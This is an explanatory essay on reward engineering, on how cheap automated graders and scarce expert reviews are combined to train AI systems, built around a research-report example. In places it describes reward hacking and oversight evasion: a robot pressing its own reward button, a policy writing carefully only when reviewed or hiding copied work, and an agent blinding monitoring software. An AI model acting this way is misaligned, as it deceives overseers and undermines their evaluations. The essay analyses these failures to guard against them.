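# Combining cheap proxy rewards with expensive human evaluations in reward engineering

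## Why training needs both a cheap score and an expensive evaluation

Reward engineering is the design of the score that a machine-learning system learns to raise. In chess, the design takes one line of code: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It is harder for work such as research or software, where judging a single piece of output reliably can take a skilled person several hours. Training requires tens of thousands of scores, and no organisation can supply hours of skilled attention for each one. Engineers therefore train mostly on a substitute score that is quick to compute, and use the few careful judgments they can obtain to correct that substitute and check the result.

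The training method is reinforcement learning. A system makes an attempt (an episode) and receives a number for it (the reward), and an algorithm then adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, describes a policy as a function from states to actions, which may either fix one action for each state or give every action a probability. A language model is the second kind, so it can answer the same request with two quite different reports. Reinforcement learning makes whichever report scored higher more likely.

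The expensive evaluation is the slow, multi-step human judgment of an output that a project uses as its standard of quality. The evaluator is the person or team who carries it out. A proxy reward is a cheap score, usually automated, that replaces this evaluation during training. One common proxy is a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgments, whose predictions serve as the reward. Another is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria such as "every figure has a source").

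### The running example

Suppose a company trains a language model to draft research reports (all figures here are illustrative). An expert takes four hours to review one draft, opening the sources, redoing the calculations and deciding whether the conclusion follows. At $100 an hour, each review costs $400. An automated grader, here an LLM judge with a rubric, scores the same draft for 4 cents. The company expects the model to produce 100,000 drafts during training. Its review budget, the total it can spend on expensive evaluations, is $40,000.

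| | Automated grader | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | $0.04 | $400 |
| All 100,000 drafts | $4,000 | $40 million |
| Expert time for all 100,000 | none | 400,000 hours |
| Drafts that $40,000 would cover | 1,000,000 | 100 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 400,000 hours is 200 years of one expert's time, so the company can review only 100 drafts, one in every thousand. Training on those 100 scores alone would waste the other 99,900 drafts, while training on the grader alone would rely on its scores matching the expert's.

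### What goes wrong with a proxy alone

Much of the early progress in reinforcement learning came from games, where this problem is easy to miss. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that Atari games come with a score and board games have a clear winner, but answering emails or running a business comes with no reward function. People have to supply one for such tasks, and the easiest kind to supply is based on something they can measure.

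*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) observes that no perfect definition of good driving exists. But everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so designers can at least reward a vehicle for avoiding accidents. If that reward arrives only at the end of an accident-free trip, it is sparse, and the vehicle learns nothing along the way about which turns were good. A designer may then add a denser reward, such as a penalty at every step equal to the squared distance from the goal. This penalty is easy to compute, but in a maze it can encourage the wrong behaviour, because an agent can reduce its distance to the goal by travelling around the outside of the maze instead of through it.

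OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* says that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well, but sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous actions. A project cannot tell which is happening from the proxy score alone. In the running example, a rubric that rewards citations may give full marks to a draft whose twenty sources all exist but do not support its claims. The grader's average score rises whether or not the sources support the claims. If training goes on long enough, it may reach over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the score from the expensive evaluation falls.

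Judging well tends to be expensive because checking something can take much more work than producing it. A painter can make a derivative picture by looking at one existing picture, but a judge who wants to be sure that a picture is original has to compare it with every existing picture. Similarly, a model writing a research report can make a false statement about a source in a second, but an expert has to find and read the source to check it. A cheap grader is cheap largely because it skips this work, so its errors are likely to be concentrated in the things experts spend hours checking.

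### Where the term comes from

Dewey (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, stated the principle that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and more autonomous, designing their rewards becomes both more important and more difficult. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, borrowed the name "reward engineering" for a line of research. Arbital's *Reward engineering*, dated 24 January 2016, is a wiki copy of a post from his blog on AI control.

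Christiano had in mind algorithms that replace a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient, machine-learned proxy. One of his examples is the generative adversarial model. Nobody can write down a formula for "looks like a real photograph", so engineers train one network to tell real photographs from generated ones and another to fool it. He expected the approach to matter for controlling AI because the objectives there depend on expensive human feedback. The first application listed on Arbital is the situation in the running example: people have direct access to the objective they care about, but it is "just too expensive to frequently evaluate". His simple proposal was to train a learner to predict human judgments and use its predictions in place of real feedback. Such a learner is now called a reward model. He proposed the category tentatively and doubted that its tools and techniques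 were really distinct.

In another post, Christiano defined the reward engineering problem. *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, summarises it as designing feedback so that, if the agent learns to get high reward, people are happy with its behaviour. The post assumes an overseer smarter than the agent, perhaps a person working with AI tools. The overseer could score the agent's behaviour directly, provide examples for the agent to imitate, or act while an algorithm infers the goals behind the actions. Imitation and inference both run into trouble when the agent can't do what the overseer does. Direct scoring avoids this, but the newsletter calls it "very time-inefficient" and suggests semi-supervised techniques as a possible remedy.

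Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "reward engineering" has a broader meaning. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) uses "reward shaping" for supplemental rewards that make a problem easier to learn, by analogy with animal training, and "reward engineering" for a broader set of techniques that includes writing a reward function from scratch or having another algorithm design it. Much of that work aims to make learning faster. In one part of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, an expert who already has the optimal policy designs rewards that help a learner reach it sooner. The expert in the running example has no optimal policy, so the project has to rely on her judgment of whether a given draft is good, which she can make only after spending four hours with it.

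### The expensive evaluation stays the objective

Christiano's answer to rewards that are hard to compute has three parts, the first of which is to keep the real reward as the objective. He accepts that a simple proxy may be necessary to get the optimisation to work, but objects to redefining the problem around it, which is tempting when the real reward is complicated.

Second, the proxies serve as hints. Almost every possible string of text is a worthless report, so a learner that received only the expert's verdicts would rarely have a success to learn from. Partial credit for promising drafts helps it improve before it can write a good report. Early in training the learner might optimise mostly for the hint, but the weight should move towards the real reward as training proceeds. Demonstrations, such as reports written by experts, are another kind of hint.

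The third part is the resulting learning problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees the true reward in only some episodes. Let N be the number of episodes and F the number in which the evaluator supplies a true reward, also called a label. In the running example, N is 100,000 and F is 100. The learner aims for a high true reward across all the episodes, including the 99,900 without labels. Unlike ordinary training on a small dataset, this setting includes unlabelled episodes that still have a true reward, which the learner has to estimate from whatever else it can observe, including the grader's score. The policy must also be unable to tell in advance which drafts will go to the expert. Otherwise it could learn to write carefully only when she will read the draft.

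A measure of efficiency for this setting has to count labels as well as episodes. Algorithms are usually judged by how well a policy performs after N episodes. Christiano suggested judging them by how well it performs for a given value of N + 1000F, where F is the number of labelled episodes. The running example, with 100,000 episodes and 100 expert reviews, scores 100,000 + 1,000 × 100, or 200,000. A method that reached the same quality with half as many episodes and twice as many reviews would score 250,000, which is worse. Labelling every episode would bring the total to 100.1 million. The factor of 1,000 is a round number that a project can replace with its own price ratio. In the running example, one expert review costs as much as 10,000 automated grades, but the ratio of review to episode is lower because an episode also includes the cost of generating the draft.

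Whether an expensive evaluator is affordable depends on the cost of each judgment multiplied by how often training needs one. If a judgment costs ten times as much as running the policy for one episode, labelling one episode in ten doubles the total cost, and labelling fewer adds less than the cost of running the policy. Christiano outlined an algorithm that combines several kinds of labels, each more expensive than the last.

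One doubt about the proposal is that a few evaluations may hold too little information to determine the true reward. Suppose the expert scores drafts from 0 to 10, and her scores have a standard deviation of 2. A hundred reviews of randomly chosen drafts would then estimate the average quality to within about 0.4 points either way. But they would provide very little information about which of eight drafts for a particular question is best, and training relies on comparisons of that kind. The project still depends on the proxy for those comparisons, so the scheme can work only to the extent that the proxy's errors are regular enough for a hundred reviews to expose.

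The other doubt is about the learner. A system with a simple, fast reward can test a great many candidate actions against it. A system with a slow, complicated reward has to build a rough internal model of the evaluator and search against that, and it may end up less capable than a competitor that optimises something crude. Argument alone can't settle either doubt, because both depend on how much a given learner can extract from a given number of labels. Results from an easier case are somewhat encouraging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al.) reported solving Atari games and simulated robot tasks with human feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions, the same fraction as 100 reviews in 100,000 drafts. But some novel behaviours in that work took only about an hour of human time in total to train, while a single review in the running example takes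 four hours.

### The reward button

A reward button illustrates the difference between a hint and an objective. A user might press the button whenever a household robot has done something well. Pressing it takes little effort, and the robot can observe the press in every episode.

If a button press defines good behaviour, then anything that produces a press is good, whether the robot tidies the kitchen, hides the mess in a cupboard, pesters the user until she gives in, or holds the button down itself. A robot that held the button down would not have misunderstood its goal.

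If the robot treats a button press as information about good behaviour, its goal is to behave in a way the user would rate highly if she investigated the episode properly, as she occasionally does. Most presses follow real tidying, so they are good evidence and the robot should pay attention to them. But a press the robot made itself is no evidence of good behaviour, and a user who investigated would give a low mark to an episode in which the robot seized the button. The robot therefore gains by learning when presses are reliable, but not by pressing the button itself.

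*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to the whole reward function. Designers make sure that a reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind, but optimising the same reward in a new environment may do harm. The paper therefore treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in the context the reward was written for. The method infers the true objective from the written reward and the training environment, and plans cautiously where that objective is uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this helped reduce the side effects of badly specified rewards. In the running example, a rubric that the company wrote after reading last year's drafts is decent evidence of what it wants from similar drafts, but weaker evidence for judging whatever the policy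 produces after 50,000 training episodes.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm increases whatever reward it is given, without treating that reward as evidence of anything else. If the company trains only on the grader's score, that score is the objective, even if the company's documents describe it differently.

### A budget for each output

An AI system can produce more outputs than people have time to evaluate carefully, even if they could judge any one of them given long enough. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that this case is more central to overseeing advanced AI than the one discussions often start from, in which outputs are too subtle for any human to understand. For example, when an AI system submits a change to a large code base, a reviewer who studies the instructions, the surrounding code, the new tests and the record of what the system did can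 usually tell whether the change is good and whether it plants a vulnerability, but five minutes is often not enough time to do this.

A project therefore has to decide, deliberately or by default, how much human labour to spend on each output, and that amount determines which faults it can detect. If the company in the running example spread its $40,000 evenly over 100,000 drafts, each would get 40 cents, which buys 14.4 seconds of the expert's time, enough to notice a missing table. If it spent the money on only 100 drafts, the expert would have time to find a misread source, but the company would have no direct knowledge of the other 99,900.

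Shlegeris grants that the distinction between "cannot judge" and "cannot afford to judge" disappears at the extreme, because properly reviewing a subtle enough output would cost more than the entire project. He focuses on outputs that evaluators could afford to judge because he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a system would pass the review an ordinary action gets, but implausible that it would pass a review backed by the project's whole budget. Someone who expects systems to quickly surpass their evaluators' abilities will be less confident that extra review time would help.

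Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways a review process can be too slow. It can have low throughput, meaning it delivers few judgments for a given budget, or high latency, meaning each judgment takes a long time to arrive. One expert who completes ten reviews in a 40-hour week needs ten weeks for the 100 reviews. Four experts finish in two and a half weeks for the same money, but each score still takes at least four hours. To shorten that, the company would have to divide a single review among several people, which works only if the steps do not depend on one another.

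Latency matters because the policy keeps changing. If it updates every ten minutes, for example, a four-hour review describes the model as it was 24 updates ago, and training on the model's latest outputs works worse when labels arrive late. If reviewers must approve an action before a system carries it out, the system also has to wait. Delay matters less when the company uses a review to check the grader, because the grader stays the same until someone changes it. If the expert finds in week three that the grader gives high marks to drafts with misread sources, it is probably still doing so, and the company can fix the rubric before grading the next 10,000 drafts.

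## Designing the expensive evaluation step by step

An expert with four hours and no instructions will probably start at the first page of a draft and check whatever looks odd. A protocol, or written sequence of steps, makes her spend part of that time looking for faults she would never notice by reading the draft. Two experts who follow it also do the same work on the same draft, so a gap between their scores is more likely to reflect a difference in judgment.

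In this invented example, a bus company with 40 diesel buses asks whether to switch to electric ones. The draft recommends replacing all 40 at once. An electric bus costs $150,000 more than a diesel bus and, according to the draft, saves $25,000 a year, so it would pay back the extra cost in six years. The expert reviews the draft in seven steps.

1. List the considerations that could change the verdict. She writes this list from the client's question, before reading the draft: purchase price, running costs, annual mileage, winter range, chargers and the connection to the electricity grid. The draft never mentions chargers or the grid connection, which would cost $1 million together. Someone taking a quick look checks what is on the page and rarely notices what is missing.
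2. Gather evidence on each consideration. She opens the study behind the $25,000 figure. Its buses drove 60,000 miles a year, while the client's drive 30,000, so the saving is closer to $12,500 and the payback time closer to 12 years. A quick check would pass this citation, because the study exists and the draft copies its number correctly.
3. Inspect how the model made the draft. The log of its searches shows that it opened three studies and cited only the one with the largest saving. She could not have learned this from the draft, however long she spent reading it.
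4. Predict what happens if the client follows the advice. The company keeps a bus for 12 years. Over that time the 40 buses would save $6 million, which only covers their extra price, and the client would still be $1 million down on chargers and the grid connection. The draft's own figures imply a gain of $6 million.
5. Compare the draft with an alternative. A second draft on the same question has clumsier prose and no charts, but it recommends a trial of five electric buses on the longest routes, where they save most. A client who follows it risks much less money. A reader who saw only the first draft might never have thought of a trial.
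6. Reach a verdict on the whole draft. She gives the first draft 3 out of 10 and the second 6.
7. Record the reasons. She notes the mismatched mileage, the missing grid connection and the two omitted studies. From the 3 alone, an engineer could not tell which line of the automated grader's rubric to change.

The first step matters most for training, because the policy can neglect anything the list omits. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* warns that if evaluators neglect one aspect of an outcome, the agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. It suggests having a second agent point out what the list leaves out, and a colleague could do the same for the expert.

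She also has to be able to check each item. *DREAM* (2026), which builds evaluation checklists for research reports, has people rate the items for relevance, clarity and verifiability, and some of them for sound method. "The analysis is insightful" would score poorly on clarity, whereas "the savings come from routes as long as the client's" would score well.

People miss a good deal when they gather evidence. In *FactReview* (2026), participants picked out the verifiable claims in research papers before seeing an automated system's output. They found 68.3% of the valid claims that they and the system found in total, and they marked 53.6% of claims as unverified. A review record should therefore list the claims the expert did not check, or engineers may assume that she confirmed them. *DEER* (2025) describes a careful procedure for checking claims. Two evaluators with a master's degree or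 similar experience separately judged whether the cited source supported each of 100 claims, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They rated the source's reliability separately, because it doesn't determine whether the source supports the claim.

Scoring every item on a checklist doesn't replace judging the work as a whole. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* and first tried a detailed rubric for each project. Some work, particularly in design, could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so they switched to judging the whole. The bus draft might likewise get full marks for its charts, citations and structure, even though its advice would lose the client money.

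### Seeing how the model made the draft

An evaluator can be smarter than the policy and still misjudge its work. Christiano's example is a copied picture, since a judge can rule out copying only by checking every existing picture. The computation that produced the picture contains information about where it came from, but the evaluator may not have access to that information.

His condition for direct scoring is that the evaluator knows more than the policy about what is good. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this formally. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and B(y) the evaluator's score for it. B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the policy if, roughly, nothing the policy has access to would help it predict the evaluator's errors. From the policy's position, maximising the score is then the same as maximising the true value. Suppose an original chapter deserves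 8 and a copied one 2, but the expert can't tell them apart and gives both 7. The policy has the information that distinguishes them, so the condition fails and training doesn't favour the original.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. Earlier studies had asked reviewers to score such work for novelty, but Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts rated each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the methods of one or two earlier papers). After the suspected sources' authors checked the claims, 24% of the documents kept a score of 4 or 5. The figure was 36% when counting cases where those authors could not be reached. One of the copied proposals had been a showcase example in an earlier study, whose expert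 reviewers had not spotted the source.

In four cases, the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, which suggests that people told to suspect copying will sometimes find it where there is little. An accusation of copying therefore needs a second check before it affects a reward.

Gupta and Pruthi also measured how much easier the judgment becomes once the evaluator has the source. They had a language model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and asked two 2024 models to detect the copying. With the original paper supplied, both were correct about 89% of the time. When they had to search for it, accuracy fell to 51% for one and 69% for the other. Newer models may search better, but most of the difficulty lay in finding the right paper, and a log of the process removes much of that work. If the log lists 30 pages that the model opened, the expert can compare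 the draft with those before considering the rest of the literature.

A log won't show what the model memorised during earlier training, because the model can use that material without opening anything. One proposed remedy is to let the evaluator see the policy's thought process as well as its output. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluator then has to understand something about how that particular policy thinks.

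Another remedy is to train the policy to explain itself. It would point out whatever the evaluator needs to know, including similarities to existing work. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers a policy that maximises the evaluator's score plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. A problem arises when a good explanation lowers the evaluator's score. Suppose a draft with a copied chapter gets 8 if the policy stays silent about the copying and 3 if it admits it, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 3. The policy would then get a total of 6 for admitting the copying, which is less than the 8 it gets for staying silent.

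Raising the bonus to 6 makes honesty worth 9, which solves that case, but it also rewards drafts for being easy to explain. A plain draft that scores 6 and comes with a full explanation would total 12. It would beat an excellent draft that scores 9 but earns a bonus of only 2, for a total of 11, because the policy can only partly explain the judgment behind it. Christiano thought that training a policy to do both jobs would need a new approach. For the running example, it is safer to rely first on logs that the policy does not write, and to treat its own explanations as leads to check.

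### Effects that arrive after the verdict

The expert predicted what the bus company would gain or lose over 12 years, and nobody can delay training that long to check her prediction. Christiano gives the example of a policy whose decisions matter over 40 years. No learning algorithm can receive feedback on these outcomes in time, so the reward has to include the evaluator's forecast. The evaluator therefore has to predict what will happen and judge how good it would be.

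If it is safe to act on an output, the company can do so and show the expert the early results, so that she doesn't have to predict everything without evidence. For instance, it could show the bus draft to the client's finance manager and record which questions the draft leaves unanswered. Any information that could have been used for training can be given to the expert instead, and she can use it to predict the remaining results.

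The drawback is that the policy learns to give advice that she expects to work, so her foresight limits what it can achieve. Evaluators can avoid this problem by leaving out projects whose results take time to appear, as Mazeika and colleagues did with projects such as improving a website's search ranking. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company that sells long-range advice can't do the same.

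Early results can also mislead. Suppose a policy defends a computer network, and the evaluator gives a high score whenever the monitoring software reports no attack. An action that keeps the software from detecting attacks then scores as well as one that stops them. The evaluator could protect herself by approving only actions whose benefits she understands in advance, but a policy trained this way would never use methods that work reliably for reasons that are hard to discover. If she approves those methods because they have worked before, she is relying on the monitoring again. Christiano regards reasoning from past success as too important to give up, despite this risk. A protocol can at least make the evaluator write down whether she approved a recommendation because she followed the reasoning or because similar advice had worked before, and approvals of the second kind should be checked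 later.

### Comparing two drafts instead of rating one

People are bad at giving consistent numbers. An expert who gives a draft 6 on Monday might give it 7 on Thursday, and that gap can be larger than the real difference between two drafts. Christiano gives the example of measuring how a cup of coffee affects someone's life by separately estimating her happiness a year later if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtracting. Both estimates are so uncertain that the difference would be almost entirely noise.

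He therefore suggests asking the evaluator for a comparison, C(a, a′), of how much better output a is than output a′. C is antisymmetric, meaning C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). If the expert thinks the second bus draft is 3 points better than the first, comparing them in the reverse order gives −3. He hopes the error in a comparison depends on how far apart the two outputs are, rather than on how large or uncertain their separate values are.

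An illustrative calculation shows how much side-by-side comparison can help. Suppose two drafts have true qualities of 6.0 and 6.5, and each separate rating has an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the two ratings has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41, and the expert rates the better draft higher only 64% of the time. Now suppose that nine-tenths of the error variance comes from things that affect both drafts equally, such as how strict she feels that day or what she assumes about diesel prices. These cancel in a side-by-side comparison, leaving a variance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so she picks the better draft 87% of the time.

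To get the same precision from separate ratings, she would need to average ten independent ratings of each draft, which takes 20 reviews and costs $8,000. A comparison costs at most as much as two reviews, or $800, and perhaps less, because two drafts on one question often cite the same sources. The saving depends on how much of the rating error is the same for both drafts. If the expert is too generous to polished prose and only one draft is polished, the comparison still contains that error.

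Comparisons can also capture preferences that no set of scores could represent. An expert might prefer draft A to B, B to C, and C to A, because each pair draws her attention to a different strength. Christiano handles such preferences by treating training as a zero-sum game in which two agents propose outputs a and a′ and receive C(a, a′) and C(a′, a) respectively. At equilibrium, neither agent proposes anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. In the three-draft cycle, if every preference is equally strong, each agent proposes each draft a third of the time.

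However, the client can follow only one of the two recommendations, so the expert has to guess what the results of the other would have been. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better draft is good enough to send, so the company should keep an absolute score alongside it, as the expert does when she gives the two bus drafts 3 and 6.

### One unit for unlike considerations

The first bus draft has better charts, and the second has better advice. To say how much better the second is overall, the expert needs a common unit, which Christiano calls a yardstick. With dollars as the yardstick, she asks how much money would make the client indifferent between the two drafts. Because an extra dollar means less to someone who already has many, Christiano also gives a version with probabilities, in which she asks what chance of swapping one draft for the other would be worth one dollar. If a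 1-in-1,000 chance is worth a dollar, the size of the comparison is the inverse of that chance, 1,000.

The unit makes no difference for one person with settled preferences, because changing it multiplies every value by the same number. It matters when the policy is uncertain about what the evaluator would want on reflection. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she would prefer draft A by $100, and a 10% chance that she would decide money hardly matters and would need $100,000 to make up for losing draft B. Draft A's average advantage is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100,000, or −$9,910, so draft B wins by a wide margin. The unlikely view determines the result largely because a dollar is worth so little under it.

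Christiano recommends a yardstick whose value stays fairly stable whichever view is right, such as a basket that combines a minute of the user's time with a small fraction of a day's income. If two sensible yardsticks lead to different decisions, he thinks people need to consider carefully how they are using reinforcement learning in that case. The choice of yardstick also affects fairness when one policy serves many clients. A rich client may be willing to pay more than a poor one for the same improvement, so a yardstick in dollars would give the rich client's wishes more weight.

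The dollar value of a task is a poor substitute for this judgment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's collection of professional tasks for testing models, valued each task by multiplying the hours an expert needs by the median wage for the occupation. The average for the public tasks was $398. That figure estimates what the work costs to produce, but a report valued at a few hundred dollars this way can lead a client to lose a million, as the bus draft shows.

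### Expert grading in 2025 and 2026

The two large grading projects of 2025 used several of the seven steps, in different combinations.

| | Patwardhan and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What graders study first | The request and its reference files | The brief, input files and a professional's finished work |
| What they judge | Two or more unlabelled pieces of work | The AI's work against the professional's |
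| Verdict | A ranking | Worse than the reference, acceptable to a reasonable client, or better |
| Written reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Average time | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Agreement between graders | 71% | 94.4% |

Mazeika and colleagues asked graders to judge as a reasonable client would, not by their own taste, and settled each verdict by a majority of three. Their agreement figure is far higher than the other project's, but agreement was easier to reach because most of the AI work was plainly unacceptable. The best agent's work passed on only 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. When two graders in the same project compared pairs of AI outputs, with ties allowed, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

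The 71% is not high either. The measure counts half a point when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, and graders who picked winners by coin toss would score 50%. So even after more than an hour, one expert's preference is noisy evidence of what another would prefer. Experts also disagreed when Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and asked other experts how bad it was. In about 23% of those ratings, the experts judged the model's work the better of the two. In around 29%, they called it bad or catastrophic, where "catastrophic" covered work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. Asking a second question of this kind adds the forecast that a plain ranking leaves out.

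Grading methods also differ with the type of question. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes using blind comparisons for open-ended queries because a second report gives evaluators a "reference anchor" when nobody can write down a full standard. For more constrained tasks in finance and law, it uses rubrics that experts refine over several rounds. Some of the same discipline now appears in instructions for automated judges. Under the prompt in *WorkFactory* (2026), a judge must inspect each submission separately before comparing them, and record the criterion, the winner and a pointer to the evidence for every decisive comparison.

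Blinding graders takes more than removing model names. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names from the files but didn't change the style, so graders may have recognised a model that habitually wrote in the first person, or one that sometimes mentioned its own name. Blinding also conflicts with the third step of the bus review, because a log of searches and tool use could easily reveal which system did the work. In both of the large projects, graders worked from finished files. The company in the running example can blind its graders and still show them the log, since both drafts come from the same policy.

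### "For all that the agent can tell"

No protocol will capture exactly what people want, but Christiano proposes a standard that an evaluation might meet. The reward should capture our preferences "for all that the agent can tell". If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one people would prefer. The expert may still make mistakes, as long as the policy can't predict them.

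In the bus case, suppose the original savings study contained a measurement error that nobody could have known about. The expert's score would be wrong, but the review would still meet the standard because the policy could not have exploited the error. The review would fail the standard if she had skipped the search log, because the policy had access to the record of the two omitted studies and she did not.

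Meeting the standard does not protect the client from events that neither the expert nor the policy can foresee, such as a collapse in diesel prices. The standard also does not settle whose preferences count. The bus company's passengers and the people who live along its routes also have an interest in cleaner air, and a review based on the client's question may give that interest no weight.

The standard also becomes harder to meet as the policy improves. A protocol that suits a weak model may fail once the model can recognise which sources the expert tends not to open. The company can't list everything its policy can detect, so it can't directly verify that the policy is unable to predict the evaluation's errors. But it could look for violations by giving a few drafts a much longer review and checking whether any visible feature, such as length or number of tables, predicts how far the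 ordinary score was too high. If one does, the policy could in principle predict the error too.

A harder objection is that training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether or not the policy could have predicted why they scored well. The policy could therefore settle on a phrase that happens to mislead the expert, without representing it as misleading. One reply is that training changes a policy gradually, so an expert who keeps checking should have a chance to catch the habit while it is still rare. This assumes that she recognises the phrase as a fault and that training remains gradual.

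## How much time and help the evaluator needs

The running example simply assumes that the expert has four hours per draft. An evaluation can serve as the standard of quality only if more time would rarely change the verdict. If drafts that pass a four-hour review often fail an eight-hour one, the four-hour review is just a better proxy than the automated grader, and training towards it can go wrong in the same way. The company can find out by experiment how many hours the expert needs.

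### Testing whether more time changes the verdict

The company picks drafts at random and has experts judge each one acceptable or unacceptable at several time limits. For each increase in the limit, it divides the cost of the extra time by the number of verdicts that changed. It settles on the limit beyond which a changed verdict costs more than it is worth.

Suppose it does this with 100 research reports at $100 an hour and gets the following results (all invented).

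| Step | Extra cost for 100 reports | Verdicts that change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | $7,500 | 22 | $341 |
| 1 hour to 4 hours | $30,000 | 9 | $3,333 |
| 4 hours to 8 hours | $40,000 | 2 | $20,000 |

Whether $3,333 is a good price depends on what a wrong verdict costs. If a wrong verdict leads engineers to fix the wrong part of the rubric, and correcting that mistake costs about $5,000, the company should pay for four hours but not eight. Four hours also meets the definition of a standard reasonably well, because doubling the time would change only 2 verdicts in 100.

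The full test takes 800 hours and costs $80,000, twice the company's review budget. Testing 20 reports costs $16,000, and half of that pays for four-hour reviews the company wanted anyway. But 20 reports are weak evidence, because even if none of the verdicts changed between four and eight hours, the true rate of change could be as high as 14%. At that rate, a sample of 20 would show no changes about one time in 20. Even in the full test, two changes in 100 reports would be compatible with a true rate of 7%, at which each change would cost about $5,700.

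The company also has to decide whether the same expert or a fresh one gives the later verdict. Keeping the same expert saves time because she reads the draft only once, but she may defend what she has already written, which would make the verdicts look more stable than they are. A fresh expert avoids this problem, but two experts often disagree even when they have the same amount of time, as the graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' project did. A company that uses fresh experts therefore needs to measure how often two experts disagree when given equal time, as a baseline. If two four-hour experts disagree on 15 reports in 100, and a four-hour expert and an eight-hour expert disagree on 17, the extra time explains only about 2 of the 17 disagreements.

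Recording the direction of each change also helps distinguish noise from bias. If 11 of the 22 early changes go from acceptable to unacceptable and 11 go the other way, the 15-minute verdicts are noisy but about right on average. If 20 of the 22 are downgrades, short reviews are too generous, and a policy trained on them will learn to write whatever wins undeserved approval.

### A stable verdict can still be wrong

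Extra time helps only if the expert can use it to find what she missed. Suppose she mistakenly believes that electric buses keep their advertised range in winter. She won't check the range however long she has, so her verdict on a draft that relies on it won't change. Her verdict also won't change if she can't see the evidence she needs, for example because the company never gives her the log of the model's searches.

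Paid code reviewers had a similar problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes per example, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments overall. They also noticed that some reviewers didn't know the software libraries involved, and another hour with the code might not have helped those reviewers much.

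Planted faults can reveal such blind spots. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The company could similarly take ten sound reports and replace a savings figure in each with one from a study of much longer bus routes. If four-hour reviews catch six of the ten faults and eight-hour reviews catch the same six, more time won't solve the problem, and the expert may need a different protocol or a colleague who knows buses. A good result on planted faults isn't conclusive either, because a model's own faults may be different. In the study, the inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average than the bugs reviewers had already found in ordinary work.

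### An early attempt to predict slow judgments from quick ones

If quick judgments could predict slow ones, a project could collect many quick judgments and only a few slow ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, built a dataset to test this. In one task, people estimated whether a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" was true, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds to give a probability, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. In the other task, people judged claims by American politicians and journalists and could search the web, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The estimation task drew 18,577 judgments from 619 people, and the political task drew 7,974 from 594.

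The researchers then hid most of the slow judgments from their prediction algorithms, to simulate a project that could collect only a few. The table shows the mean squared error (lower is better) in predicting people's slow answers with a simple regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question.

| | All slow judgments kept for training | About 3% kept | Always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
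| Estimation | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Political claims | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.137 |

With only 3% of the slow judgments, the regression kept 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50% on the estimation task, and about 70% on the political one, though this advantage was small to begin with. The regression did not use the wording of the question or who was answering, but more elaborate methods designed to use this information mostly did worse.

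Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be good for testing algorithms. The quick and slow judgments were so similar that an algorithm could learn little about the effect of extra time. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made it hard to tell differences in skill from luck. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn which kinds of question people find hard. In a pilot with paid online workers, the researchers struggled to design payments that discouraged both answering 50% every time and looking up the answers, so they switched to volunteers.

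If few verdicts change between two time limits in the company's test, the first limit may have been long enough, or the second may have been too short for the evaluator to do anything new, just as four minutes of mental arithmetic is not very different from 15 seconds of it. The company should therefore choose limits that each allow a new kind of work. In 15 minutes the expert can read the draft, in an hour she can open its main sources, and in four hours she can redo the calculations and look for missing considerations.

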